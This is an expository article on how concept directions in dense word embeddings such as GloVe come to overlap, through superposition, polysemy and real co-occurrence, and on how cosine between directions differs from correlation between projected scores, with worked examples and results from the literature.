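# Correlated concept directions in dense word embeddings, and what sparse transformations do to them

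## Word embeddings, concept directions and two ways to measure their correlation

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its vector, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. In a dense embedding, each vector has a few hundred numbers, nearly all of them non-zero. Researchers use embeddings to study meaning, partly because many concepts appear in them as directions. For example, one direction runs from words for small things to words for large ones, and another runs from masculine words to feminine ones. A word's position along one of these directions serves as its score for that concept.

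Concept directions often overlap, even when the concepts are unrelated, so a word's score on one affects its score on the other. Sparse methods, which rewrite each vector as a combination of a few items from a long learned list, are one proposed remedy. Whether they help depends on the source of the overlap, which in turn depends on how the vectors are produced.

### From counts to vectors

GloVe (Global Vectors) is one of the most widely used dense embeddings. Pennington, Socher and Manning introduced it at Stanford in *GloVe* (2014), and it is still in use. Carlson, Bauer and Manning released new English vectors in *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025), with the same weighting settings and an updated vocabulary (the 2014 set had no vector for "covid").

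The embeddings are computed from a table of co-occurrence counts, $X$. The entry $X_{ij}$ counts the occurrences of word $j$ within ten words of word $i$, each weighted by $1/d$, where $d$ is the distance in words between the two. Dividing $X_{ij}$ by the row total $X_i$ gives $P(j|i)$, the probability that a word near $i$ is $j$.

Pennington and colleagues argue that the ratios of these probabilities encode meaning. In their example, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is only 0.085 times as probable. The ratio is 1.36 for "water", which is related to both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which is related to neither. It is far from 1 only for the words that distinguish ice from steam.

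A logarithm turns ratios into differences. Suppose each word has a vector $w_i$, each word in its role as a neighbour has a second vector $\tilde w_k$, and the dot product $w_i^\top \tilde w_k$ equals $\log P(k|i)$. Then

$$(w_{\text{ice}} - w_{\text{steam}})^\top \tilde w_k = \log \frac{P(k|\text{ice})}{P(k|\text{steam})},$$

so the difference between two word vectors holds whatever distinguishes the two words in use. Every concept direction discussed below rests on this fact.

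GloVe finds the vectors by weighted least squares. It minimises

$$J = \sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\,\bigl(w_i^\top \tilde w_j + b_i + \tilde b_j - \log X_{ij}\bigr)^2 .$$

$V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, $w_i$ and $\tilde w_j$ are the word and neighbour vectors (typically 300 numbers each), and $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ are single numbers, one per word in each role, that account for how common the word is overall. The function $f$ weights each cell of the table by its count, with $f(x) = (x/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and 1 above that. A pair with a count of 1 gets a weight of about 0.03. Empty cells, which make up 75 to 95 per cent of the table and have no logarithm, get a weight of zero. Pennington and colleagues kept the exponent 3/4 because it worked a little better than 1, not for a theoretical reason.

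Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them step by step to reduce $J$. The vector people download for each word is the sum $w_i + \tilde w_i$ of its two trained vectors.

### What the objective leaves open

The vectors enter $J$ only through the dot products $w_i^\top \tilde w_j$. Take any rotation $Q$, that is, any matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$, and apply it to all the vectors at once:

$$(Qw_i)^\top (Q\tilde w_j) = w_i^\top Q^\top Q\, \tilde w_j = w_i^\top \tilde w_j .$$

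Every error term stays the same, and so does $J$. Each solution therefore has infinitely many rotated copies that fit the counts equally well, and $J$ is no lower for a copy in which, say, the seventeenth coordinate represents size. Because training also starts randomly, each run ends up in its own orientation, as *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports. Comparing a word's raw vectors across two runs is therefore not meaningful.

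Real GloVe vectors, however, do not look like an arbitrary rotation. Stanford NLP, which distributes them, shows a plot with marked bands along individual coordinates and attributes the bands to the model multiplying vectors component by component. The bands grow stronger with word frequency and probably have no linguistic origin, so the coordinates have some structure but no guaranteed meaning.

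Rotations preserve lengths and angles, but *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) describes a larger set of transformations that need not. For any invertible matrix $C$, replacing $w_i$ by $Cw_i$ and $\tilde w_j$ by $(C^{-1})^\top \tilde w_j$ leaves the dot products $w_i^\top \tilde w_j$ unchanged, but $C$ can stretch the space and so change angles. The GloVe objective therefore does not fix the angle between two word vectors or between two concept directions.

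Carrington and colleagues stretched the 300 coordinates of a GloVe embedding to raise its agreement with human similarity judgements on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs. The rank correlation rose from 0.371 to 0.560. This shows how far the angles between vectors can move, but it doesn't provide a method for making better vectors, because they tuned the stretch on the test itself. However, when they tried 1,000 random transformations, the original vectors scored towards the top of the range. Training seems to produce a reasonable geometry for reasons that the training objective does not explain.

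*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the cosine, the standard measure of angle, can be arbitrary in linear matrix-factorisation models. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) blames training objectives that leave angles unconstrained, and proves that fixing all vectors at length one removes the ambiguity under arbitrary rescaling of the coordinates. This is a fair defence of the cosine, but it does little for GloVe, whose objective has no such constraint. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) goes further and concludes that analysts should prefer quantities that are unchanged by any invertible map.

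### Concept directions and semantic projection

If the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" encodes physical phase, the difference between those for "big" and "small" should encode size. It also encodes every other way those two words differ, so researchers usually average the differences over several such pairs and hope that the unrelated parts cancel out.

That only works if the differences between word pairs for one concept point in roughly the same direction. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or masculine), and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. The logarithm of co-occurrence relative to chance is then a sum with one term per attribute. When two words differ in a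 single attribute, subtracting one from the other cancels all the other terms, so king − queen equals man − woman exactly. The pattern holds when they add noise or delete most of the vocabulary, and the model agrees well with counts from Wikipedia.

In the simplest version of this model, where each attribute is present half the time and the embedding has enough dimensions for all of them, directions for different attributes are at right angles. Overlap in a real embedding must come from something this version leaves out. For example, attributes may occur together in actual language, or there may be more features than dimensions, so that features have to share dimensions (superposition).

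Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, ran the main test of concept directions in GloVe. For size, they took three words at one end (large, big, huge) and three at the other (small, little, tiny), subtracted each "small" vector from each "large" vector, and averaged the nine differences. The result, $a$, equals the mean of the first three vectors minus the mean of the second three. The score of a word with vector $v$ is its projection on $a$, the dot product $a^\top v$.

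Suppose "big" is (2, 3) and "small" is (1, 1), so that $a$ = (1, 2). Then "horse" at (3, 2) scores 3 + 4 = 7 and "mouse" at (2, 0.5) scores 2 + 1 = 3, which ranks the horse as larger.

Variants differ in how they scale the vectors. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) scale each difference to length one before averaging ten of them, so that one far-apart pair doesn't dominate. They score words by cosine, which also divides out the length of the word's own vector.

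The subtraction is essential because nearly all vectors share a large common component, and subtracting one pole from the other cancels it. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) gives this explanation when it applies the same construction to models trained on images and text. Grand and colleagues found that projecting onto one end of the scale alone gave a median correlation of 0.06 with human ratings, compared with 0.47 for projecting onto the difference.

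Grand and colleagues use dolphins and alligators as their motivating example. The two animals are similar in size, somewhat different in intelligence and very different in danger, but the distance between their word vectors is a single number. Projecting the vectors onto a separate direction for each feature should recover the separate comparisons. To test this, Grand and colleagues paired nine categories (animals, cities, professions, first names and so on) with subsets of 17 features. In each experiment, 25 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate every item in one category on one feature. The researchers dropped four pairings on which the raters hardly agreed, which left 52 experiments to compare with projections in a 300-dimensional GloVe space.

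The median correlation of 0.47 comes from those 52, and adjusting for noise in the ratings raises it to 0.52. The projection put two items in the same order as the raters a median of 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlations vary widely, with 0.94 for first names by gender and a slightly negative value for cities by cost. Results can also be uneven within one category, as they were for animals.

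| Feature, for 34 animals | Correlation with human ratings | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Wetness | 0.79 | 76% |
| Size | 0.67 | 74% |
| Danger | 0.60 | 70% |
| Speed | 0.36 | 62% |
| Intelligence | 0.08 | 55% |
| Weight | 0.07 | 51% |

The weight direction fails for animals, which is surprising because big animals are mostly heavy, so an embedding that orders animals by size should come close to ordering them by weight. The reason may be that words such as "heavy" and "light" have many other meanings in English. The intelligence direction also fails for animals but reaches 0.65 for first names and 0.61 for sports, so a direction can work for one set of words and be useless for another.

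Grand and colleagues also compared the directions themselves. A single difference line had an average cosine of 0.533 (an angle of 57 degrees) with the mean of the other eight lines for its own feature, and 0.095 with the mean line of a different feature. They describe the features as "effectively orthogonal to each other", but an average over many pairs of features can hide a few that overlap heavily. Even if every cosine were exactly zero, that would not show that the features are independent.

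### Cosine between directions, correlation between scores

People say that two concepts "correlate" in an embedding and may mean either of two things. One is the cosine between the concept directions $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\sqrt{a^\top a \cdot b^\top b}} .$$

The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, and it depends only on the words used to build the directions. The other measure is the correlation between scores, computed by projecting the same set of words on $a$ and on $b$ and correlating the two sets of projections. Kozlowski and colleagues report both measures and explain that correlated projections describe the data points, whereas the cosine describes the axes.

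A short derivation connects the two. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the word vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the average of $(v-\mu)(v-\mu)^\top$. The covariance between the scores $a^\top v$ and $b^\top v$ is the average of $a^\top(v-\mu)(v-\mu)^\top b$, which is $a^\top \Sigma b$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\text{corr}(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma a \cdot b^\top \Sigma b}} .$$

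This is the cosine formula with $\Sigma$ inserted. If the word vectors vary equally in all directions, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the two measures agree. Otherwise they can differ widely, because the correlation gives more weight to the directions in which the word vectors vary most.

If $\Sigma = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, the cloud is twice as wide along the first axis as along the second. The directions $a = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$ have cosine $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$. However, $a^\top \Sigma b = (4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$, and $a^\top \Sigma a$ and $b^\top \Sigma b$ are both $(4 + 1)/2 = 2.5$, so their correlation is $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$.

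For example, four words at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) have exactly this $\Sigma$. Leaving out the common factor $1/\sqrt2$, their scores are 3, 1, −1, −3 on $a$ and 1, 3, −3, −1 on $b$. Words that score high on one concept also score high on the other, even though the two directions are perpendicular. This happens because both directions have a positive component along the first axis, where most of the variation is.

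Scores can also be uncorrelated when the directions are not orthogonal. If we keep $a$ and replace $b$ with a vector along (1, −4), $a^\top \Sigma b$ is zero and the scores are uncorrelated, but the cosine is about −0.51. The cosine alone therefore does not show whether the scores are correlated.

Two practical points follow from the formula. $\Sigma$ depends on which words go into it, so the correlation between size and danger scores may be one thing across animals and another across the whole vocabulary, while the cosine stays the same. And small word sets are noisy: with 34 animals, two unrelated columns of scores will show a correlation beyond ±0.34 about one time in twenty. (Anyone who scores words by cosine, as Kozlowski and colleagues do, needs the $\Sigma$ of vectors already scaled to length one.)

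Rotating the embedding leaves both measures unchanged, but stretching it with an invertible $C$ changes them, provided the analyst rebuilds the directions from the stretched word vectors. Using correlation instead of cosine therefore does not remove the freedom that Carrington and colleagues describe.

### When a correlation is spurious

If the size and danger scores of animals correlate at 0.6, that correlation alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong with the embedding. Large animals are often more dangerous, and people write about them accordingly, so an embedding with no correlation between the two scores would miss a real relationship.

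A correlation between two concept scores is spurious if it comes from the embedding's geometry or the measuring method and has no counterpart in usage or human judgement. An embedding that places "nurse" near the feminine end of a gender direction because writers use the word that way does not show a spurious correlation, even if the association is unwelcome.

The second half of the definition refers to something outside the embedding, so it can't be checked from the vectors alone. The obvious outside standard is human ratings. We can ask people to rate the same words on both scales, then compare the correlation between their ratings with the correlation in the embedding. If the ratings of size and danger also correlate at 0.6, the embedding has reproduced a real association, but if their correlation is near zero, the 0.6 needs another explanation. Noise in the ratings pulls their correlation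 towards zero and could make an accurate embedding look wrong, although the effect is small with 25 raters per item (in the data of Grand and colleagues, the median correlation between the two halves of a rater group was 0.94).

The other standard is a set of features known to be independent. Following Korchinski and colleagues, an experimenter can generate artificial words whose attributes are independent by construction and embed them. Any correlation between the recovered scores beyond chance is then an artefact. The result is easier to interpret than a comparison with ratings, but it is about artificial words.

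With either measure, each direction has to be shown to capture its own concept before a correlation between the two can be interpreted. Scores for animals on GloVe's intelligence direction correlate with human ratings at only 0.08, so the direction hardly measures intelligence in animals. If those scores correlated with size, that would not be evidence that the embedding links size with intelligence.

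## How storing many features in few dimensions makes unrelated directions overlap

Words differ in thousands of features, including size, danger, gender, tense, region and formality, but a 300-dimensional GloVe space has room for only 300 directions at right angles. If an embedding encodes more than 300 features, some of their directions must overlap, even when the features are unrelated. Storing more features than dimensions, known as superposition, is therefore a plausible explanation when the scores for two unrelated concepts correlate. Simple geometry shows that the effect is smaller than one might expect.

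### Signal plus interference

Suppose that $m$ features describe every word, and that $z$ lists their values for one word: $z_1$ might be the size of the thing, $z_2$ its danger. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, a vector of length one, and the word's vector $x$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m = Dz .$$

The matrix $D$ has the $d_i$ as its columns. Without a subscript, $d$ is the number of dimensions. Superposition is the case $m > d$.

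If "big" and "small" differ only in feature $i$, their difference is a multiple of $d_i$. Projecting a word on the size direction then amounts to taking the dot product $d_i^\top x$, which works out as

$$d_i^\top x = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j .$$

The first term is the value we want. The sum is the interference, to which each other feature contributes its value times the cosine between its direction and $d_i$. If the directions for size and danger have a cosine of 0.2, a word with a danger value of 3 gets 0.6 added to its size score, whatever the size of the thing it names.

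Choosing a better readout vector can't fix this for every feature. To pick out feature $i$ alone, a vector $r$ would need $r \cdot d_i = 1$ and $r \cdot d_j = 0$ for every other feature $j$. With more directions than dimensions, at least one $d_i$ is a linear combination of the others, so no such $r$ exists for it.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

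$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The table shows the resulting scores for words that have a feature (1) or lack it (0).

| Features $z$ | Vector $x$ | Scores on the three directions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
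| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A word with all three features has the same vector as a word with none.

Suppose the features are independent across the vocabulary, each with variance $s^2$. The first score is $z_1 - \frac12 z_2 - \frac12 z_3$ and the second is $z_2 - \frac12 z_1 - \frac12 z_3$. Their covariance is $(-\frac12 - \frac12 + \frac14)s^2 = -\frac34 s^2$, and each has variance $(1 + \frac14 + \frac14)s^2 = \frac32 s^2$. The correlation between the scores is therefore −0.5, although the features are uncorrelated.

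This is a spurious correlation in the strict sense. Words that score high on one feature tend to score low on the next, and human ratings of the same words would show nothing of the kind. (The correlation equals the cosine here because this word cloud is equally wide in every direction.)

### How much overlap to expect in 300 dimensions

A cosine of −0.5 is large, and it arises because a plane has only two dimensions. In higher dimensions, even directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, their cosines average zero and have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) give the equivalent result in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, as a mean squared overlap of $1/d$. If we rotate the space so that one of two unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's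 $d$ coordinates sum to one, so by symmetry each square averages $1/d$.

In 300 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.058$, and about 95 per cent of pairs have a cosine between −0.11 and 0.11. The most extreme cosines depend on the number of pairs. 2,000 random directions form about two million pairs, of which roughly a thousand have an absolute cosine above 0.2, and the largest is about 0.28.

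A training procedure might find a better arrangement than a random one, but only up to a limit that Lloyd Welch published in 1974. For any $m$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $m > d$,

$$\max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}} .$$

Strohmer and Heath (2003), in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, sketch a short proof. The dot products form an $m \times m$ matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to $m$. At most $d$ of them are non-zero, so their squares sum to at least $m^2/d$. This sum equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix entries. The diagonal contributes $m$, so the squares of the $m(m-1)$ overlaps sum to at least $m^2/d - m$. Their average square is therefore at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$, and so is the largest.

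For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 0.5, so the arrangement at 120 degrees is the best possible. For 2,000 vectors in 300 dimensions, the bound is 0.053, so at least one pair must have an absolute cosine that large or larger.

The proof also shows that the root-mean-square overlap cannot fall below 0.053, however the directions are arranged. Random directions already achieve 0.058, so training could hardly reduce it, though it could make the overlaps more even, so that no pair comes near 0.28.

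Real language models have overlaps of about this size. Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps between output vectors for different tokens (words or pieces of words) in four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap roughly followed one over the number of dimensions. They measured token vectors rather than concept directions, but the results suggest that training on language doesn't increase the typical overlap much.

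Packing many features into few dimensions alone produces many small overlaps. A cosine of 0.4 between the directions for size and danger would be about seven standard deviations from zero, which is too large for the shortage of dimensions to explain.

The figure of 0.058 assumes that the directions spread over all 300 dimensions. If they occupy fewer, chance overlaps are larger. Grand and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.095 between directions for different features, about twice the average absolute cosine of random directions in 300 dimensions (0.046). Random directions in about 70 dimensions would also average 0.095, so the overlap they found could still be due to chance. A cosine of 0.4 would be far outside the chance range even in 70 dimensions.

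### Several senses in one vector

One source of larger overlaps is ambiguity. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but GloVe gives it a single vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that this vector is approximately a weighted sum,

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie}_1} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie}_2} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie}_3} + \dots,$$

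where $v_{\text{tie}_1}$ is the vector that "tie" would have if the corpus used it only for clothing, and so on. None of the weights is negative.

Their argument starts from a simple model of how text arises. At each point in a text there is a topic vector $c$, and the probability of each word is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$, so words whose vectors point the same way as the topic are more likely. There are two ways to estimate the topic around an occurrence of "tie". Given that word alone, the expected topic is a fixed linear transformation of $v_{\text{tie}}$. Given the whole window of text, it is a fixed linear transformation of the sum of the vectors of all the words in the window. The two estimates have to agree on average, so a word's vector must be a linear transformation of its average context:

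$$v_w \approx A \times (\text{average of the context vectors of } w),$$

with the same matrix $A$ for every word.

If 70 per cent of the occurrences of "tie" concern clothing and 30 per cent concern matches, its average context is 0.7 times the average clothing context plus 0.3 times the average match context. Because $A$ is linear, the vector for "tie" is the same weighted average of the vectors for its two senses.

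Arora and colleagues first tested the context formula by fitting $A$ on two thirds of the vocabulary and predicting the GloVe vectors of the remaining third from their contexts. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the real vectors, compared with 0.58 for the context averages without $A$.

To test the sum itself, they created artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word with a single made-up word, and trained a vector for it on the altered corpus. The original words' vectors serve as the vectors for its two senses, so their predicted sum can be compared with the trained vector. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine between the predicted and trained vectors was 0.91 for GloVe. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

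In a second test, Arora and colleagues estimated a vector for each sense in WordNet, a lexical database, from its definition and example sentences. The GloVe vectors of ambiguous words had an average cosine of 0.72 with the nearest combination of their sense vectors. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the nearest combination of three sense vectors. Real senses fit the sum less closely than artificial ones, although a paragraph of dictionary text is also a crude way to estimate a sense.

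We can be more confident that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors than we can be about the weights. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) used Wikipedia links to label which sense of a noun each occurrence had ("apple" the food or "apple" the company). They trained one vector per word and one per sense, then trained classifiers to detect from a vector which of 34 classes a word belonged to. They compared ordinary word vectors with two artificial sums of the sense vectors, one weighted equally and one weighted by frequency. In 300 dimensions, their best classifier scored 0.84 out of 1 on the equal sums, 0.80 on the ordinary vectors and 0.77 on the frequency-weighted sums. This suggests that the true weights favour rare senses somewhat more than the theory predicts. Even so, detection fell sharply for senses that made up less than about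 30 per cent of a word's uses.

These results matter for concept directions because the vectors of the words that define a direction include all of those words' senses. "Light", for example, is the opposite of both "heavy" and "dark". Suppose it is one of three words at the light end of a weight scale, and its vector has equal weight and brightness components. Averaging over the three words reduces the brightness component to a third of the weight component. The resulting direction has a cosine of $\frac13 / \sqrt{1 + \frac19} \approx 0.32$ with brightness, even if the weight and brightness features are exactly perpendicular. This is more than five times the standard deviation from chance packing.

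Arora and colleagues call their finding "linear superposition", which means a weighted sum and doesn't by itself require more features than dimensions. They then used sparse coding to describe all the 300-dimensional word vectors as weighted sums of about 2,000 shared directions, far more than the number of dimensions.

### Sparsity and packing in toy models

We can estimate from random directions how much overlap to expect if an embedding holds 2,000 features, but this doesn't explain why training would store that many. The best-known explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial data whose features were all known.

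Each example was a list of feature values $z$. A feature was zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list to $x = Dz$ in fewer dimensions and then tried to rebuild it as

$$\hat z = \text{ReLU}(D^\top D z + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $b$ is a list of trainable offsets. Apart from these two additions, and the fact that the directions need not have length one, this is the dot-product readout from above.

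Without the ReLU, the network stored the $d$ most important features in perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as most features were non-zero at once. As the features became sparser (more often zero), it began to store more features than it had dimensions. At first it put them in opposite pairs, with one feature at $+1$ and another at $-1$ on the same line. With more sparsity, the feature directions formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

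Storing two features in opposite directions on one line shows why sparsity matters. The stored value is $x = z_1 - z_2$, and the network recovers the features as $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. If only one feature is active, both estimates are correct because the ReLU removes the negative interference. The estimates are wrong only when both features are active. If each is independently active 5 per cent of the time, exactly one is active in 9.5 per cent of examples and both in only 0.25 per cent. If each is active half the time, both are active in a quarter of examples, which is too often for the arrangement to be useful.

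Small interferences also add up. If ten other features are active at a value of 1 and their directions are random in 300 dimensions, the total interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} \times 0.058 \approx 0.18$. With 300 active features, the standard deviation reaches 1, as large as the signal. Packing 2,000 features into 300 dimensions therefore works only if each word has few of them.

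For several years, the standard view was that overlap is a drawback of storing extra features, and that a good arrangement keeps it low and filters out the rest. This view fits word embeddings imperfectly. Neither GloVe's objective nor semantic projection contains a ReLU, so negative interference affects a concept score in full. Elhage and colleagues themselves point out that a purely linear model never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

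They also found an early sign that networks arrange correlated features differently. When features tended to be active together, the networks placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, the networks merged a correlated pair into a single direction representing their sum. Features that rarely occurred together pointed in opposite directions. But most of the experiments used independent features, which are rare in real data.

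### When interference helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues repeated the toy experiment with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and cut the corpus into about 1.8 million chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. They recorded which of the 10,000 words each chunk contained as a list of ones and zeros. They then trained a network of the same form as Elhage and colleagues' to compress each list, usually into a few hundred dimensions, and rebuild it.

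In this setting, a feature is the presence of a word, so a feature's direction is that word's vector. $x$ represents a whole chunk of text, not a single word as in GloVe. The advantage is that the features are known exactly and their correlations come from actual language.

Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap made the reconstruction better. An extreme case shows how. Suppose two words always occur together, so that $z_1 = z_2$, and the network has one dimension for both. If each has a direction of length $1/\sqrt2$ along it, the readout for the first word is

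$$\tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 = z_1 .$$

The word's own signal supplies half of the correct value, and the interference supplies the rest. Prieto and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear networks, the interference exactly makes up what is missing from each signal if the features vary together so closely that $d$ dimensions capture all their variation.

Their trained networks, which did have a ReLU, also used interference in this way. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, a network explained more than half of the variance when the words appeared in real text, but almost none when it received one of them alone. In 81 per cent of the test chunks that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset suppressed the false positive. Similarly, when the network received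 "Christmas" alone, it reconstructed the word at only 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" supplied much of the rest.

The same mechanism explains larger shapes. January occurs more often near February and December than near August, and the vectors of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. No two of these vectors were perpendicular, but a purely linear readout still recovered the months, explaining 98 per cent of the variance.

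A network's size and training affected how much it relied on helpful interference. Related words clustered strongly in 200 dimensions and less strongly in 800, but the clusters returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Sharing directions needs smaller weights than giving every feature a full-length direction and filtering out the interference. One 800-dimensional network used both mechanisms, with a linear readout sufficient for the 522 most frequent words and the ReLU needed for 4,073 others. Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

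An experiment with ordinary word vectors had supported the same conclusion eight years earlier. In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) added up the vectors of all the words in a film review and tried to recover the words from the sum. Trained vectors needed only about half as many dimensions as random ones, even though they overlap more and, in theory, vectors with less overlap should work better for this task. When the researchers replaced the reviews with random collections of words, the trained vectors did worse than the random ones, so their overlaps helped only with words that tend to appear together.

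For embeddings trained on co-occurrence counts, there is also a more direct argument. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on a result that such models learn the strongest patterns (the top eigenvectors) in a matrix whose entries are approximately

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

the logarithm of how much more often words $i$ and $j$ occur together than chance would predict. If the embedding had enough dimensions for the whole matrix, the dot product of two word vectors would simply equal this number, at least when the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Overlap between word vectors is then what the training is meant to produce, and a shortage of dimensions only blurs it.

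Karkada and colleagues use this to predict the circle of months from co-occurrence counts, and the prediction closely matches embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The circle remained in embeddings of moderate dimension even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. Many other words vary with the season, and their co-occurrence counts with the months are enough to put the months in order. Two directions can therefore overlap because their words appear with the same other words, even if they never appear in the same sentence. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry, with the chords in Bach's chorales as one example.

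Storing many features in few dimensions produces small cosines by chance, positive or negative, that are unrelated to meaning. If two concept directions have a cosine of 0.4, chance is a less likely explanation than the features occurring together in the text, or the words chosen for the two scales sharing other senses.

An overlap that reflects real usage can still distort the scores, because compression tends to exaggerate correlations. Suppose size and danger have a true correlation of 0.6, equal variances and a mean of zero, and only one dimension is available to store them. Using it for size alone preserves all the variance of size and none of danger. If both directions lie along it with length $1/\sqrt2$, each readout is $(z_1 + z_2)/2$, which captures 80 per cent of the variance of each feature. Sharing the dimension preserves more variance in total, but it makes the two readouts identical,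 which raises their correlation from 0.6 to 1.

Compression makes the scores less accurate for words that don't fit the correlation. A manatee is large and harmless, so its size score would be too low and its danger score too high. With 300 dimensions the effect is milder but in the same direction, because compression discards the weakest patterns of variation first, and the difference between two correlated features varies less than what they share. If human ratings of size and danger correlated at 0.6 and the embedding's scores at 0.8, the embedding would reflect a real association but exaggerate its strength.

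## Correlations between concept directions that reflect meaning

Concept directions would overlap even in an embedding with unlimited dimensions, because people connect many of the concepts with each other. Psychologists measured these connections decades before anyone trained a word embedding, and their results help show how much of the overlap in an embedding reflects language itself.

### Three factors in human ratings

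In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales with opposite adjectives at the two ends, such as soft–hard or ugly–beautiful. For example, raters decided whether "dictator" was closer to "smooth" or "rough". This method, the semantic differential, produces a table with a row for each word and a column for each scale. In 1958, Jenkins, Russell and Suci published one such table, with 30 students' average ratings of 360 words on 20 scales.

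The columns are strongly correlated. People tend to call soft things kind and strong things big. Principal components analysis summarises such patterns. It finds the weighted sum of the scales that varies most across the words, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If 20 scales were uncorrelated and varied equally, any three components would account for 15 per cent of the variance. Osgood's group consistently found that the first three accounted for more than 70 per cent. They interpreted these as evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive), and the same three factors appeared in many countries.

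Moderate correlations are enough to produce a dominant principal component. If every pair of $k$ scales correlates at $r$, the first component holds a share $(1 + (k-1)r)/k$ of the variance. For 20 scales and $r = 0.3$, that share is 34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the scales were uncorrelated.

However, when Osgood's group chose scales with unrelated meanings, the three factors explained only a small part of the variance. Osgood concluded that the method captures how people feel about things and misses much of what words refer to. The ratings therefore give good reason to expect overlap between kind–cruel and soft–hard, but much less to expect it between wetness and speed.

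Dimensions that researchers design for other purposes also correlate. In 2016, Binder and colleagues proposed 65 dimensions of meaning based on neuroscience. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* that some pairs of these dimensions correlate above 0.8. They regard this as redundancy and use six broader dimensions instead, but human ratings for three of the six (vision, action and space) also correlate.

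Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to split word vectors into parts, one for each of the six dimensions. Their best part for vision predicted vision ratings with a correlation of 0.90 and ratings on the other five dimensions with an average correlation of 0.22. No method could remove all of the correlation with the other dimensions without losing accuracy, because the ratings themselves are correlated. For example, if vision and space ratings correlate at 0.4, a perfect predictor of vision ratings also correlates at 0.4 with space ratings.

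### Overlap as a means of generalising

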